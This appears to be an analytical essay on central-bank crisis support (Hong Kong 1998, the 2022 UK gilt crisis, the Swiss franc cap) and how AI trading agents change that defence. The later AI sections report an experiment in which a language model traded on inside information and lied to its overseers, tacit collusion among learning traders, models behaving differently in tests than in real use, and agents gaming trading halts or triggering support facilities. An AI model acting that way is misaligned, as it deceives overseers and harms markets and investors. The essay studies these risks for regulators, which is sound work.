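It could do this because it had nearly US$100 billion in foreign reserves and almost no public debt, so traders could not expect it to run out of money, as they could with Britain in 1992. Its banks were sound. Shares had already fallen so far that they were more likely to be cheap than expensive. The attackers' bets were concentrated in one futures market, a few funds held a large part of them, and many of the contracts expired on a known date.

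China's share purchases in the summer of 2015 show what can happen when most of these conditions are missing. After a boom financed by borrowing, share prices fell by about a third in under a month. State-backed funds then bought shares worth, by common estimates, more than a trillion yuan, and the authorities restricted short selling and stopped large shareholders from selling. Prices recovered for a few weeks and then fell below their July low in late August. China had far more money than Hong Kong, but its shares were still expensive, and most of the sellers were shareholders who needed to repay loans, so the government could not stop them by causing losses to short sellers.

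## Pricing and ending support so that it is not exploited next time

Hong Kong's share purchases in 1998 cost the attackers money. Most rescues instead help people who took a risk that went wrong. Others who see this may come to expect a rescue and take greater risks themselves, which economists call moral hazard.

Suppose the failure of a group of firms would cost the economy $80 billion and rescuing them would cost $70 billion. Once the crisis has started, the authority should rescue them. Before the crisis, it would prefer the firms to expect no help, because they would then keep enough cash to survive on their own. But the firms can compare the same costs, so they won't believe a threat to let them fail.

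### Why firms take the same risk together

Some kinds of support do about the same harm however many firms need them. If a central bank cuts interest rates to save banks, for example, it also makes borrowing cheaper for people with bad projects. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) shows that such support gives each bank a reason to copy the others' risk-taking.

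Imagine ten equal banks. Each can keep enough cash to survive a crisis, or invest the cash and earn an extra $1 billion a year. Each year has a 5% chance of a crisis, in which a bank without cash would lose $30 billion. That is an average loss of $1.5 billion a year, so a bank that expects no help should keep the cash. Each bank failure would cost the rest of the economy $20 billion, and an interest rate cut that saved every bank would cost it $70 billion.

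The authority will cut rates to save four banks but not three, because the failure of three would cost only $60 billion. A bank that gambles alone therefore loses an average of $0.5 billion a year, while one that gambles along with at least three others gains $1 billion, so either every bank keeps its cash or none does. If all ten gamble, they are right to expect a rate cut, because the authority is right to spend $70 billion to prevent $200 billion of damage.

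Expected rescues also give banks a reason to choose the same kind of risk. If nine banks have bet on property, the tenth has a reason to avoid betting on oil, since a fall in the oil price would ruin it alone. This reverses investors' usual preference for assets that do well when others do badly. In Farhi and Tirole's model, the prospect of a more severe crisis can make banks less careful, because it makes a rescue more likely.

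Splitting the ten banks into a hundred smaller ones would not help, because just as much money would be at risk at the same time. Farhi and Tirole would instead require banks to hold enough cash beforehand. If supervision is expensive, the authority could supervise only seven of the ten. The other three would then keep cash too, since three failures are too few to prompt a rescue.

A cheap rescue aimed at individual banks would remove their reason to copy each other, but they would still have a reason to gamble. If the authority could save any one bank for $7 billion, it always would, so each bank could gamble regardless of what the others did.

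### How British pension funds came to need a buyer

Gilts are British government bonds. Their prices fall when their yields, the interest rates they offer buyers, rise. By 2022 pension schemes had put more than £1 trillion into liability-driven investment (LDI), a strategy in which a scheme borrows to hold more long-term gilts so that the value of its investments moves in line with the pensions it owes.

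The danger came from the borrowing. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described a typical case to Parliament, illustrated here with added round numbers. An LDI fund holds £100 million of gilts, half of them bought with borrowed money. If gilt prices fall by 30%, the fund has £70 million of gilts, still owes £50 million, and has only £20 million of its own money. To bring its debt back to half the value of its gilts, it must raise £15 million from its pension schemes or sell £30 million of gilts. If many funds sell and prices fall another 10%, a fund that sold must sell another £4 million.

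On 23 September 2022 the UK government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. By the 28th, yields on 30-year gilts had risen by 1.3 percentage points. According to Wilkins (2024), in *Financial Stability and Monetary Policy*, liability-driven investment (LDI) funds typically held enough in reserve to absorb a rise of about one point. Their managers warned the Bank of England that they might soon have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day.

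Most of the pension schemes behind the funds were becoming healthier. In the first nine months of 2022, schemes' investments fell by 20% but the value of the pensions they owed fell by 36%, according to figures cited in *Thirteen days in October* (Hauser, 2022). The schemes had the money to support their LDI funds, but many needed a week or two to approve the transfer. This delay was a particular problem for funds that pooled the money of many small schemes.

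The funds may not have been counting on a rescue. The Bank had never bought gilts purely to protect financial stability, although its purchases at the start of the pandemic in March 2020 had also calmed the gilt market. A 2018 test by the Bank's financial stability committee had assumed that yields would rise by no more than one percentage point, so the funds may simply have made the same mistake as the officials. But three managers ran about 70% of the LDI market (Chen and Kemp 2023, *Putting Out the NBFire*), so the funds' mistakes had the same effect as a deliberate common gamble.

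### How the Bank priced and limited its help

On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of gilts each working day until 14 October, up to a total of £65 billion over 13 days. Yields on 30-year gilts fell by more than one percentage point on the day of the offer.

The Bank would have preferred to lend, because a borrower keeps its bonds and their risk, so a loan encourages less risk-taking than buying the bonds would. But the LDI funds already owed too much, and Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) explain in *Financial stability buy/sell tools* that more loans would have made this worse.

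At first the Bank bought only ordinary gilts with at least 20 years left to run. This range proved too narrow. By 10 October, about 80% of the gilts that LDI funds and pension schemes had sold were index-linked, meaning that their payments rise with inflation. Dealers had been buying these and selling ordinary gilts to the Bank, until they could hold no more index-linked gilts. The Bank began buying index-linked gilts too on 11 October. It restricted which bonds it would buy, not which firms it would help, so anyone who owned eligible gilts could sell them to the Bank through a dealer.

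At each auction the Bank rejected offers above a secret maximum price, which it set relative to the market price. *Price-Making and Last-Resort Market-Making in Gilts* (Allen, 2024) reports that the Bank rejected £8.4 billion of offers in total. Cunliffe's figures imply that £6.7 billion of this came in the first six auctions, when the Bank bought only £3.7 billion. Some early sellers probably wanted a good price rather than urgently needed cash.

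The discount was small. For ordinary gilts, the average yield the Bank accepted at an auction was never more than 0.05 percentage points above the market yield, which is worth roughly 1% of the price of a 30-year gilt. That was enough to keep out sellers who could get a better price elsewhere, but too small to be much of a penalty. A price that was too generous could have kept yields too low. Hauser thinks some traders first mistook the purchases for a return to the Bank's much larger programmes for stimulating the economy. If yields had stayed as low as they fell that day, the funds would have had less reason to reduce their borrowing before the purchases ended.

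Allen objects that a buyer of last resort can't just follow the market price, because its job is to find a price at which other buyers return. The Bank came close to admitting this when it could find no reliable market price for index-linked gilts and so refused to pay more than their 10 October closing prices.

For the last five auctions the Bank doubled the daily maximum to £10 billion, raising the most it could have bought in total to £90 billion. It bought £19.3 billion, about three-quarters of it in the final week. It sold everything between 29 November and 12 January, accepting only bids above the midpoint between the market's buying and selling prices. It could also refuse to sell a gilt whose price had just fallen sharply. Allen calculates that the Bank made a profit of about £4 billion.

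### Did the deadline repair the funds or endanger them?

On 11 October the pension schemes' trade association asked the Bank to consider buying bonds until the end of the month "and possibly beyond", according to Cyprus Mail's *British pension funds press BoE to extend bond buys amid cash scramble* (2022). Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, replied publicly that day: "You've got three days left now." Bloomberg's *BOE’s Bailey Has a Message for Funds* (2022) reports that the pound fell below $1.10. The next morning 30-year yields rose above 5%, which Central Banking's *BoE sticks to bond-buying deadline amid strains on UK non-banks* linked to the Bank's insistence on the deadline.

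The economists Buiter and Sibert argue that the time limit undermined the Bank's show of force. Traders who doubted that the funds could finish in time had a reason to sell before the Bank stopped buying. In *Looking through a glass onion*, Hauser (2023) answers that the deadline was critical in getting the funds to raise money quickly. The funds sold £37 billion of gilts in total and raised about £33 billion from their pension schemes. Alexander and colleagues add that the Bank's purchases increased after Bailey spoke, because the funds were selling more.

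That increase is weak evidence that the deadline worked, because the Bank began buying index-linked gilts on the same day. These made up £7.2 billion of its purchases, or about half of what it bought in the final week. Funds that had been unable to sell them could now do so, regardless of what Bailey said.

The path of yields is more informative. Chen and Kemp track how far long-term yields stood above their level of 21 September.

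| Date | Rise since 21 September | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September | 1.40 points | The Bank had not yet acted |
| 28 September | 0.34 points | Purchases began |
| 11 October | 1.21 points | Bailey refused to extend them |
| 14 October | 1.19 points | Purchases ended and the chancellor lost his job |
| 17 October | 0.79 points | His successor cancelled most of the tax cuts |
| 26 October | 0.09 points | A new prime minister had taken office |

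When the Bank stopped buying, yields were nearly as high as on the night before it started, but the funds had clearly made repairs and were no longer close to collapse. The Bank was also lucky, because only a weekend passed before the government gave up most of its plan. Nobody knows how the funds would have coped with another month of rising yields.

The deadline also faced the problem that Farhi and Tirole describe. If most funds had delayed, the Bank could hardly have let them all fail on 17 October, so a slow fund could hope that the others would be slow too. Bailey could refuse an extension more safely because the Bank was asking the funds each day how much they still had to sell. It had also arranged for banks to borrow against a wider range of bonds until 10 November, so that they could pass cash on to late funds, though hardly anyone used this arrangement. A deadline without such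 information, or without a plan for the funds that miss it, would be much riskier.

### A promise that could end only by surprise

Switzerland had the opposite problem in 2011, when frightened investors were buying francs. That September, the Swiss National Bank capped the franc's value by promising to buy unlimited euros so that a euro would never cost less than 1.20 francs. Unlike the Bank of England in 1992, it could not run out of the currency it was selling. It bought foreign currency worth 188 billion francs in 2012 and none in 2013.

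By January 2015 the pressure had returned, because traders expected the European Central Bank to start buying government bonds on a large scale, which would weaken the euro. On 12 January the Swiss National Bank's vice-chairman called the ceiling a cornerstone of its policy. Three days later the bank abolished it without warning. Within minutes a euro cost less than 0.90 francs, and over the following days it cost about one franc.

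Announcing the exit in advance would have been very expensive. If the bank had given a week's notice that the ceiling would end, and everyone expected the euro to fall to one franc, anyone could have sold euros to the bank at 1.20 francs and bought them back at 1.00, a gain of almost 17%. The bank would have lost 20 billion francs for every €100 billion that people sold. Even a rumour would have been enough to trigger this selling. Holding francs for a week at an interest rate of minus 0.75% a year costs about 0.014%, so the bet is profitable on average if the chance of an exit that week is better than about one in a thousand.

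The bank could not have withdrawn gradually either. If it had lowered the price of a euro by 0.01 francs a week, anyone holding francs would have gained about 0.8% a week. To cancel that gain, annual interest rates on francs would have had to be more than 40 percentage points below those on euros. With a gap of 0.75 points, lowering the price to one franc without creating such a gain would have taken about 24 years.

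The surprise hurt people who had relied on the promise. Some currency brokers had let customers bet on the euro with very little of their own money, because the euro seemed unable to fall below 1.20 francs. The American broker FXCM needed a $300 million loan to survive, and the British firm Alpari UK became insolvent. A promise that seems to remove a risk encourages people to borrow against it, so ending the promise does more damage the longer it has lasted.

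The Czech Republic gave traders partial notice of when it would stop holding down its currency. From November 2013 its central bank kept the euro at about 27 koruna or higher, and it later said it would not stop before the second quarter of 2017. In the months before that date, traders bought koruna worth tens of billions of euros. When the bank ended the policy on 6 April, the koruna rose by only a percent or two at first. So many traders already held it that few were left to buy, and those who wanted to take their profits had to sell. The notice invited the attack but also made the exit calmer. The bank could accept the attack because it was willing to hold all the euros that traders sold it.

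Ending the British purchases was easier because the Bank's maximum price for ordinary gilts moved with the market. When the Bank stopped buying, the market lost a buyer, but traders did not expect the price to jump away from an official level. The fixed limit on index-linked gilts could have opened a gap between the official and market prices if the Bank had kept it longer than four days.

### Has repeated support encouraged hedge funds to borrow more?

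In a common bet, a hedge fund buys American government bonds, known as Treasuries, and sells futures, which are contracts to deliver such bonds later at a slightly higher price. The profit on each bond is tiny, so the fund borrows almost all the money. If it puts in $2 million and borrows $98 million, a profit of 0.2% on the bonds after interest earns it 10% on its own money. But if the bonds lose 1% relative to the futures, it loses half of its own money.

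In March 2020 investors around the world sold Treasuries to raise cash, and Treasury prices fell relative to Treasury futures. Hedge funds had to sell too, though foreign investors and bond mutual funds probably sold more. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries in about a month. The two prices converged again, and hedge funds that had kept their positions recovered their losses.

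The trade has since grown, from roughly $500 billion before the pandemic to roughly $1 trillion in 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that hedge funds registered in the Cayman Islands held about $1.85 trillion of Treasuries at the end of 2024, though some of those holdings were for other kinds of trade. This growth looks like moral hazard, and a fund that expects the Federal Reserve to step in has a reason to borrow more.

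However, the American government's marketable debt also grew by about 70% between early 2020 and 2025, so the trade may hardly have grown as a share of that debt. Its timing does not fit well either. The trade shrank after the rescue and began to grow quickly again only in 2022, when the price difference became more profitable. Mutual funds and other investors were buying more futures, and hedge funds were selling them.

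Moral hazard may be easier to find among the funds' lenders. In 2022, American officials sampled loans against Treasuries and found that lenders had asked for no safety margin on most of them. Lenders can take this risk if they expect the Federal Reserve to support the bonds' price. But some lenders were protected by other securities they held from the same fund, and the officials had no similar sample from before 2020 for comparison. Evidence that safety margins fell after the rescue, and fell most on the bonds the Federal Reserve bought, would make the case for moral hazard much stronger.

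In April 2025, after President Trump announced large tariffs, the yield on ten-year Treasuries rose by about half a percentage point in a week. Some hedge funds closed a related bet at a loss. The Federal Reserve bought nothing, but the president of the Boston Fed said the central bank would be ready to help if markets became disorderly. Funds could learn that they would have to bear moderate losses themselves, but that a rescue remained available in a collapse.

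### Choosing the terms of support

A low price can keep out sellers who don't need help, but it can't do much to discourage funds from taking the original risk. Suppose a fund earns an extra 0.2% a year on its gilts by keeping less cash, and expects a crisis once every 20 years. The authority would have to buy at a 4% discount to cancel out that gain. In the earlier example, a fund that sold all of its £70 million of gilts at that discount would lose £2.8 million of its remaining £20 million while the authority was trying to keep it from failing.

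Conditions that apply before a crisis are therefore more promising. In 2023 British regulators told LDI funds to hold enough reserves to survive a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points, plus an additional reserve for ordinary movements. Those reserves would have covered the whole rise of September 2022. But the rule covers only LDI funds, and hedge funds have since become large borrowers in the same market, with net borrowing against gilts reaching about £100 billion by late 2025. Supervisors should watch total borrowing against a type of bond, whoever the borrowers are.

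Eligibility can also depend on preparation. In January 2025 the Bank of England opened a facility that lets pension schemes, insurers and LDI funds sign up in advance to borrow against gilts in a crisis. A member pension scheme could raise cash for its LDI fund within days without selling its gilts. This would have helped many pension schemes in 2022, but not an LDI fund that had already borrowed too much. The facility has not yet been tested in a crisis.

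A fixed end date suits a problem that the authority can measure and the firms can fix. The Bank knew which funds were in trouble and roughly how much they had to sell. In March 2020 nobody knew how long the pandemic would last, so any date would have been a guess. An authority in that position can publish the conditions for ending support, such as a return to normal trading costs. Some firms will want it to continue, so these conditions, like other triggers, should be hard for them to influence.

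An authority should also commit to selling what it buys, without publishing a timetable that traders can exploit. Hong Kong did this with the shares it had bought, and the Bank of England sold its gilts on 12 trading days when buyers wanted them. In both cases, the assets' prices had recovered after the purchases. The Swiss National Bank could not do the same because selling its euros would have pushed the franc up again. Ten years after the ceiling on the franc ended, it still held more than 700 billion francs' worth of foreign currency.

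## Adapting the defence when the traders are AI systems

The traders in the crises so far were people, or programs following rules that people had written. AI agents, which can carry out a chain of actions on their own, may soon make many trading decisions. An agent that trades for profit is still a strategic hazard, so an authority can try to deter it by making an attack unprofitable. But agents may sell faster than people, rely on the same information as each other, and respond differently to the authority's announcements.

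### Why faster traders make a run more likely

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) adapts Morris and Shin's threshold model to a market with both human and AI investors. After a shock, each investor decides whether to stay or run. The model uses five quantities:

- *θ*, the share of investors who can leave before the system fails;
- *c*, the cost of staying, such as the interest on a loan;
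- *b*, what an investor who stays receives if there is no crisis, which is more than *c*;
- *μ*, the share of investors that are AI systems;
- *p*, the chance that a human who tries to leave gets out in time. AI systems always do.

An investor who gets out neither gains nor loses anything. One who tries to get out and fails is in the same position as one who stayed. Both humans and AI systems are therefore indifferent between staying and trying to leave when staying breaks even, which happens when the chance of avoiding a crisis is *c*/*b*.

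If everyone tries to leave, all the AI systems succeed but only a share *p* of the humans do. The share of investors who get out can therefore never exceed (1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*. As in the currency model, undecided investors have no idea how many others will run, so on average they treat every number of exits between zero and this maximum as equally likely. The chance that exits stay below the threshold *θ** is then *θ** divided by the maximum. Setting this equal to *c*/*b* gives

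*θ** = (*c*/*b*)[(1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*]

Suppose *c*/*b* is 0.4 and *p* is 0.6. The threshold is 0.24 with no AI investors, 0.32 when half are AI and 0.40 when all are. A system that can survive the loss of 30% of its investors is safe in the first case and fails in the other two. The authority would have to reduce the cost of staying from 40% to 30% of the reward to bring the threshold back to 0.24 when half the investors are AI.

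In a speculative attack, faster trading has the same effect as giving traders more of the currency to sell. Speed can also come from sources other than AI, as the one-day run on Silicon Valley Bank showed.

The formula also assumes that AI investors do not reduce human investors' chance of getting out. If buyers are limited, a fast seller may take a slow seller's place. In the example, if AI investors cut humans' chance of getting out from 0.6 to 0.2, the threshold would stay at 0.24 even with half the market run by AI. Humans would lose more in a crisis, but crises would be no more likely. To tell which case is closer to the truth, a supervisor would need to know whether AI traders increase total sales in the first minutes of a shock or only change who sells first.

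### Less warning, and more chance of moving together

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to change traders' information in two other ways. AI systems may judge the state of the market more accurately, and they may all judge it the same way.

Better private information does not move the threshold in this model, but it makes runs more sudden. Suppose every investor can get out and the threshold is 0.40. If investors' estimates of *θ* can be wrong by up to 0.25 in either direction, the first investors leave when *θ* falls to 0.60, and officials can watch withdrawals grow as the system weakens. If estimates can be wrong by at most 0.05, nobody leaves until *θ* falls to 0.44, and everyone leaves once it is below 0.34. An authority that waited for withdrawals to start would then have almost no time to act.

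Shared information can remove the single threshold, as Rey's comment on Morris and Shin showed for bank runs. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI systems will share more than human traders do, because a few companies sell the data the systems learn from and successful designs spread. Smaller banks that cannot afford to build their own systems will buy from the same few suppliers.

The two effects oppose each other. A bank that trains a system on its own customers' data improves its private information, which favours a single threshold, while one that relies on a widely used model to read the news mostly improves its use of public information. We can't tell from the algebra which effect will matter more.

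Danielsson and Uthemann also doubt that AI will perform well in a crisis. Crises are rare and differ from one another, authorities deliberately keep their plans vague, and the officials in charge change, so past data contain little about the next rescue. If they are right, AI may have sharper information in ordinary markets but not in the situations where the model predicts sudden runs. They expect AI to make markets calmer from day to day but crises worse.

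### Learning algorithms in a simulated currency attack

Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, had algorithms play a two-trader version of Morris and Shin's game. An attack costs 18. If it succeeds, the attacker wins a prize that grows with the pressure on the peg. When the prize is between 0 and 100, the peg falls only if both traders attack. Above 100, one attacker is enough, and below 0 no attack works.

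The traders used Q-learning, one of the simplest ways for a program to learn from experience. Each program keeps an estimate of what it earns from attacking and another of what it earns from not attacking. At first it chooses at random, then increasingly picks whichever action has the higher estimate. After each round it updates the estimate for the action it chose, moving it 1% of the way towards what it has just earned. Yang ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, some lasting up to three million rounds.

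In the first experiment, the programs received no information about the prize. They nearly always ended up attacking together when it was above 36 and rarely did so when it was below. An attack costs 18, so a trader who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or not breaks even when the prize is 36. In a comparable experiment with people, by Jeongbin Kim and Thomas Palfrey, both players chose the risky action only about 12% of the time.

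The prize stayed the same throughout each session, so the programs could learn its value from what they earned and were not really attacking blindly. They had three million rounds in which to do this, far more than the human players had.

In a second experiment, the prize changed every round and each program saw its own estimate of it. The table shows the lowest estimate at which the programs attacked, alongside the theory's prediction and the result for Szkup and Trevino's human participants. A lower number means more attacks.

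| Typical error in each trader's estimate | Algorithms | Theory | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 35.9 | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.6 | 35.9 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 34.1 | 28.0 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 26.8 | 18.3 | 35.8 |

People attacked most readily when they knew the prize exactly, while the algorithms did so when their information was poor. The two differ less in how often they attack than you would expect from their thresholds. With the range of prizes Yang used, a person with exact information would attack in about 71% of rounds and an algorithm in 62%. With the largest errors in their information, a person would attack in about 60% of rounds and an algorithm in 67%.

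Yang concludes that regulators should give AI traders accurate private information because it makes them attack less, but this result depends on how fast the programs learn. When they adjusted their estimates by 10% after each round instead of 1%, the threshold for attacking fell from about 63 with the largest errors to about 41 with exact information, so better information made them attack more. A regulator who doesn't know how firms' systems learn can't tell whether better information would reduce attacks or increase them.

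Yang also showed the programs random numbers that had nothing to do with the prize. When each saw a different number, some mistakenly learned to attack when it was low and hold back when it was high. When both saw the same number, they attacked regardless of its value. This was sensible, because the average prize was 50 and large prizes were common enough that attacking every time earned about 2 a round even if the other trader never joined in. Yang treats the result as a sign that market sentiment can sway the programs, but they may have learned to ignore the number.

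### What these experiments can tell us about today's agents

The Q-learning programs could not read, so a central bank's promise to do "whatever it takes" would not affect them until they had lost money. Suppose the prize is 50 and the central bank raises the cost of an attack from 18 to 60, so that each attack loses 10 instead of earning 32. A program that moves its estimate of the payoff 1% of the way towards each new result would attack about 143 more times before it stopped, and one that moves it 10% of the way would attack about 14 more times.

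Agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read the announcement and may have been trained on accounts of Black Wednesday. They could respond correctly the first time, or they could all misread the announcement in the same way. Yang's results are therefore better evidence about programs that learn by trial and error than about language-model agents. Also, neither trader in the game faced a central bank that could change its mind.

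The best-known work on collusion between AI traders, by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, also uses Q-learning. Their programs traded a single asset and, without communicating, earned more than they would have by competing. In quiet markets the programs learned to hold back and to punish a rival that traded too much. In noisy markets they stopped using aggressive strategies after unlucky losses, so they all traded cautiously. If agents learned to attack a peg together in the same way, a supervisor would find no agreement between their firms, but the agents would resemble the single large trader whose presence makes a peg easier to break in the model of Corsetti and colleagues.

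Experiments with language models are fewer, and their results are more mixed. Danielsson and Uthemann cite one in which a model was told to obey securities law and maximise profit. It traded on inside information, then lied about it to its overseers. The experiment shows that an agent may break a rule it has been told to follow, but it involved only one agent, not a market.

In 2025 the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a laboratory experiment on herding with language models in place of people. Participants trade one after another and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own information than people had, and followed the crowd less. They could still be led to herd when they were told to maximise profit and herding was profitable. This is some evidence against the fear that AI traders will all trade in the same direction,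 but it is limited because the experiment gives participants different private information, while real AI traders may all be reading the same news.

Larger simulations are becoming available. FreedomIntelligence's *TwinMarket Financial AI Simulation* describes a market of language-model investors that have beliefs and goals and respond to social signals as well as prices. Its designers intend it partly for testing policies.

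### How the Bank of England's view changed

In the speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed how firms that use AI models might endanger financial stability. In April 2025 the committee itself warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (Bank of England, 2025) that trading models might learn that market stress increases their profits, and then act to make stress more likely. It also warned that models might collude without their managers intending it or knowing.

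Like the funds that bet against Hong Kong shares in 1998, such a model would still be a strategic hazard rather than an adversary, because it would cause trouble only as long as it gained from doing so.

The committee was describing a possibility, as trading firms were experimenting with autonomous strategies but did not yet seem to use them widely. The firms lacked enough good data for many markets, and their managers found the models' behaviour hard to predict. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

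In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). If the Bank found a problem, it would normally speak to the firms first and then to regulators. The committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. In April 2026 the Bank rejected the accusation and said it was already running simulations, including tests for herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

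By June the Bank was discussing controls. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, said that firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). She worried that agents might respond to the same triggers in the same way, especially if their objectives drifted from those their owners had set. Such drift would be harder to deal with than a search for profit, because an agent whose goal had changed might not stop when attacking became expensive.

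Hall returned to the subject in a November speech, *Principals and Agents*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports him saying that autonomous agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity. Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that AI agents had become more sophisticated, and that recent incidents had shown how hard they were to control, individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the Financial Policy Committee had examined what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information.

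The Bank's concern has grown mainly because agents have become more capable. The bond-market stress in its November report had a more familiar source than AI agents. Hedge funds that had borrowed heavily were cutting their positions, which helped push up French government bond yields.

### Stopping AI trading across a whole market

Breeden suggested that markets may need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch, which would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She presented this as a question for research and did not say what would trigger it or whose trades it would stop.

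A stop that covered only AI traders could work well if it came as a surprise. In the earlier example, where half the investors are AI systems, a stop that halved the AI traders' chance of getting out would lower the threshold from 0.32 to 0.22, slightly below its level in an all-human market. But if the AI traders knew when the stop would come, they could sell before it, as investors in China did in 2016 with only minutes to act.

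Danielsson and Uthemann accept that trading halts have contained the volatility caused by older high-speed programs, which usually trade one asset or a few related ones. They expect AI systems to anticipate a halt and get around it by trading in other markets. An agent that can't sell shares could sell index futures or the currency. An agent with a large enough bet elsewhere might trigger a halt on purpose.

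Stopping AI traders would also remove buyers, and could make trading more expensive, as the American short-selling ban did in 2008. If AI traders had become the main market makers, stopping them all could leave human sellers without buyers. The exchange would have to know which orders came from AI, and a firm could avoid the stop by having an employee click to approve each trade.

A narrower switch looks more useful. If one supplier's model develops a fault, the authority could stop the firms that use it from opening new positions but let them close existing ones. The authority would need a record of which firms use which models, and Danielsson and Uthemann propose such a register for critical functions. The authority could also use it to see whether a stop would remove 5% of a market's buyers or half of them.

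Breeden also suggests building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. An agent's objective might, for instance, include a penalty for the damage its sales do to the market. A firm that did this alone would earn less than its competitors, so regulators would have to require it of every firm and check that agents behaved the same way with real money as in tests.

### Central-bank help that starts automatically

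In September 2022, the Bank of England began buying gilts five days after the British government's tax announcement. Danielsson and Uthemann think an AI-driven crisis could be over in minutes or hours. They propose facilities that would supply cash automatically once a published condition was met.

Suppose a bond trades at 100 and would fall to 80 in a panic, and selling it short costs 1. Without intervention, a trader should sell short if the chance of a panic is above one in 20. If the central bank commits to buying any amount at 95, a short seller can gain at most 5 before costs, so the chance has to be above one in five. Traders who believe the promise have no reason to attempt an attack that is profitable only if the price falls below 95.

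The facility would not prevent a fall from 100 to 95. The promise would also need to be unlimited, or agents could race to exhaust it.

An automatic facility would also avoid delays like the one in March 2020, when investors kept withdrawing money from American money market funds while they waited for the Federal Reserve to start lending.

The case against a rule that traders can rely on is that it encourages them to borrow more. A fund that has to survive a fall in bond prices from 100 to 80 can hold bonds worth at most five times its own money. If it is sure the price will stop falling at 95, it can hold bonds worth 20 times its own money. Every fund would have the same reason to borrow more, just as the banks in Farhi and Tirole's model all take risks together.

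A fixed price is also dangerous when bad news justifies a lower bond price, because the bond's owners will sell all their holdings to the central bank. AI traders could do this before an official had read the news. In 2022 the Bank of England could change its maximum price at each auction, but an automatic facility would lack that protection unless it could adjust its price.

Traders could also set off the facility themselves. Suppose the central bank starts buying bonds when the price falls to 95, but pays 97 to calm the market. If the price is 96, a fund that owns £1 billion of the bonds can sell £100 million to push it down to 95, which costs the fund about £0.5 million. It then sells the other £900 million to the central bank for £9 million more than they would have fetched at 96. A learning program could find this trick without anyone having thought of it. The central bank can prevent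 it by never paying more than the price that sets off the facility.

Danielsson and Uthemann rely on AI traders anticipating the rule when they recommend automatic facilities, but worry about the same ability when they discuss trading halts. These positions are consistent if traders do best to hold when they expect a facility and to sell early when they expect a halt. An authority can therefore check any proposed rule by asking what a trader who was certain of it would do.

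Automatic lending passes this check more easily than automatic buying. If the central bank lends £85 against bonds with a face value of £100, the bonds' owner still bears the loss when their price falls to £90, and has little reason to borrow unless it needs cash. Lending could start within seconds, while officials decide whether to buy anything. But it would not have saved the British pension funds' managers in 2022, because their funds had already borrowed too much. In that kind of crisis somebody still has to buy, and setting the price is the hardest part of the decision to automate.

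### What a trial would measure

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a simulation that could begin to test these ideas. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), run jointly with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, has language-model agents manage investment portfolios in an artificial market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. Its stated aims include finding out what makes agents act alike, whether they amplify stress, and how interventions change their behaviour.

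A trial of automatic help would need to go further, because the main danger comes from what traders do before a crisis. It could give the same agents the same sequence of calm years and shocks under four policies: no help, help at officials' discretion, automatic lending and automatic purchases. The results to compare would be:

- how far prices fall, and how long before the trigger the selling starts;
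- how much the agents borrow in calm years;
- how much the central bank lends or buys, and what it loses;
- how often agents push the price to the trigger when no bad news has arrived;
- how closely agents' trades match when they use the same model, and when they use different ones.

Experimenters should publish the rule in some runs and leave agents to discover it in others, since a language model may respond to a written promise at once, while a simpler program has to learn from losses. The trial should also last for many crises, because a facility that works in the first may fail in the fifth, after the agents have learned to profit from it. The facility would succeed if it reduced losses in crises by more than the extra borrowing increased them.

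Danielsson and Uthemann suggest speeding up the Bank of England's system-wide exercise by having an authority's AI question firms' AI systems directly. The exercise could then run for many rounds instead of the Bank's two. But firms would still have reason to hide their plans, and their systems might learn to give whatever answers led to the most profitable policy for the firms.

AI traders may also behave differently in a simulation because they recognise it as one. Breeden notes evidence that some models act differently in tests than in real use. Supervisors could check for this by replaying a recent shock to the agents that traded through it, using versions from before the event. They could then compare the simulated orders with the real ones. If the agents sold much less in the replay, the authority should not rely on the simulation to set the terms of a rescue.

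## Applying the lessons to AI emergencies outside the markets

An AI emergency can begin outside financial markets, for example when a government cuts off chip exports, orders developers to stop training large models, or faces a wave of cyberattacks carried out with AI. The four questions from the first section help determine which financial lessons apply to each case.

### Sorting four AI shocks

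| Shock | Does it respond to expected policy? | Who gains if policy fails? | Does anyone want the failure for its own sake? | Does a bad price stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in AI shares and debt | Yes: investors sell or stay depending on the help they expect | Short sellers | Rarely | Usually |
| Sudden limit on chips or model access | Yes, if buyers see it coming and stockpile | Buyers with stocks, and smugglers | A rival government might | Resellers, yes; a state-backed buyer, less so |
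| Halt to large training runs | Yes: developers hurry, or split their runs | Developers that finish anyway | Rarely | Yes, if the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Wave of AI-aided cyberattacks | Yes: attackers look for weak points | Criminals, through ransoms and theft | Some hostile states | Criminals, often; states, not reliably |

In the second and third rows the government causes the shock itself, and the hazard is that firms will escape the measure.

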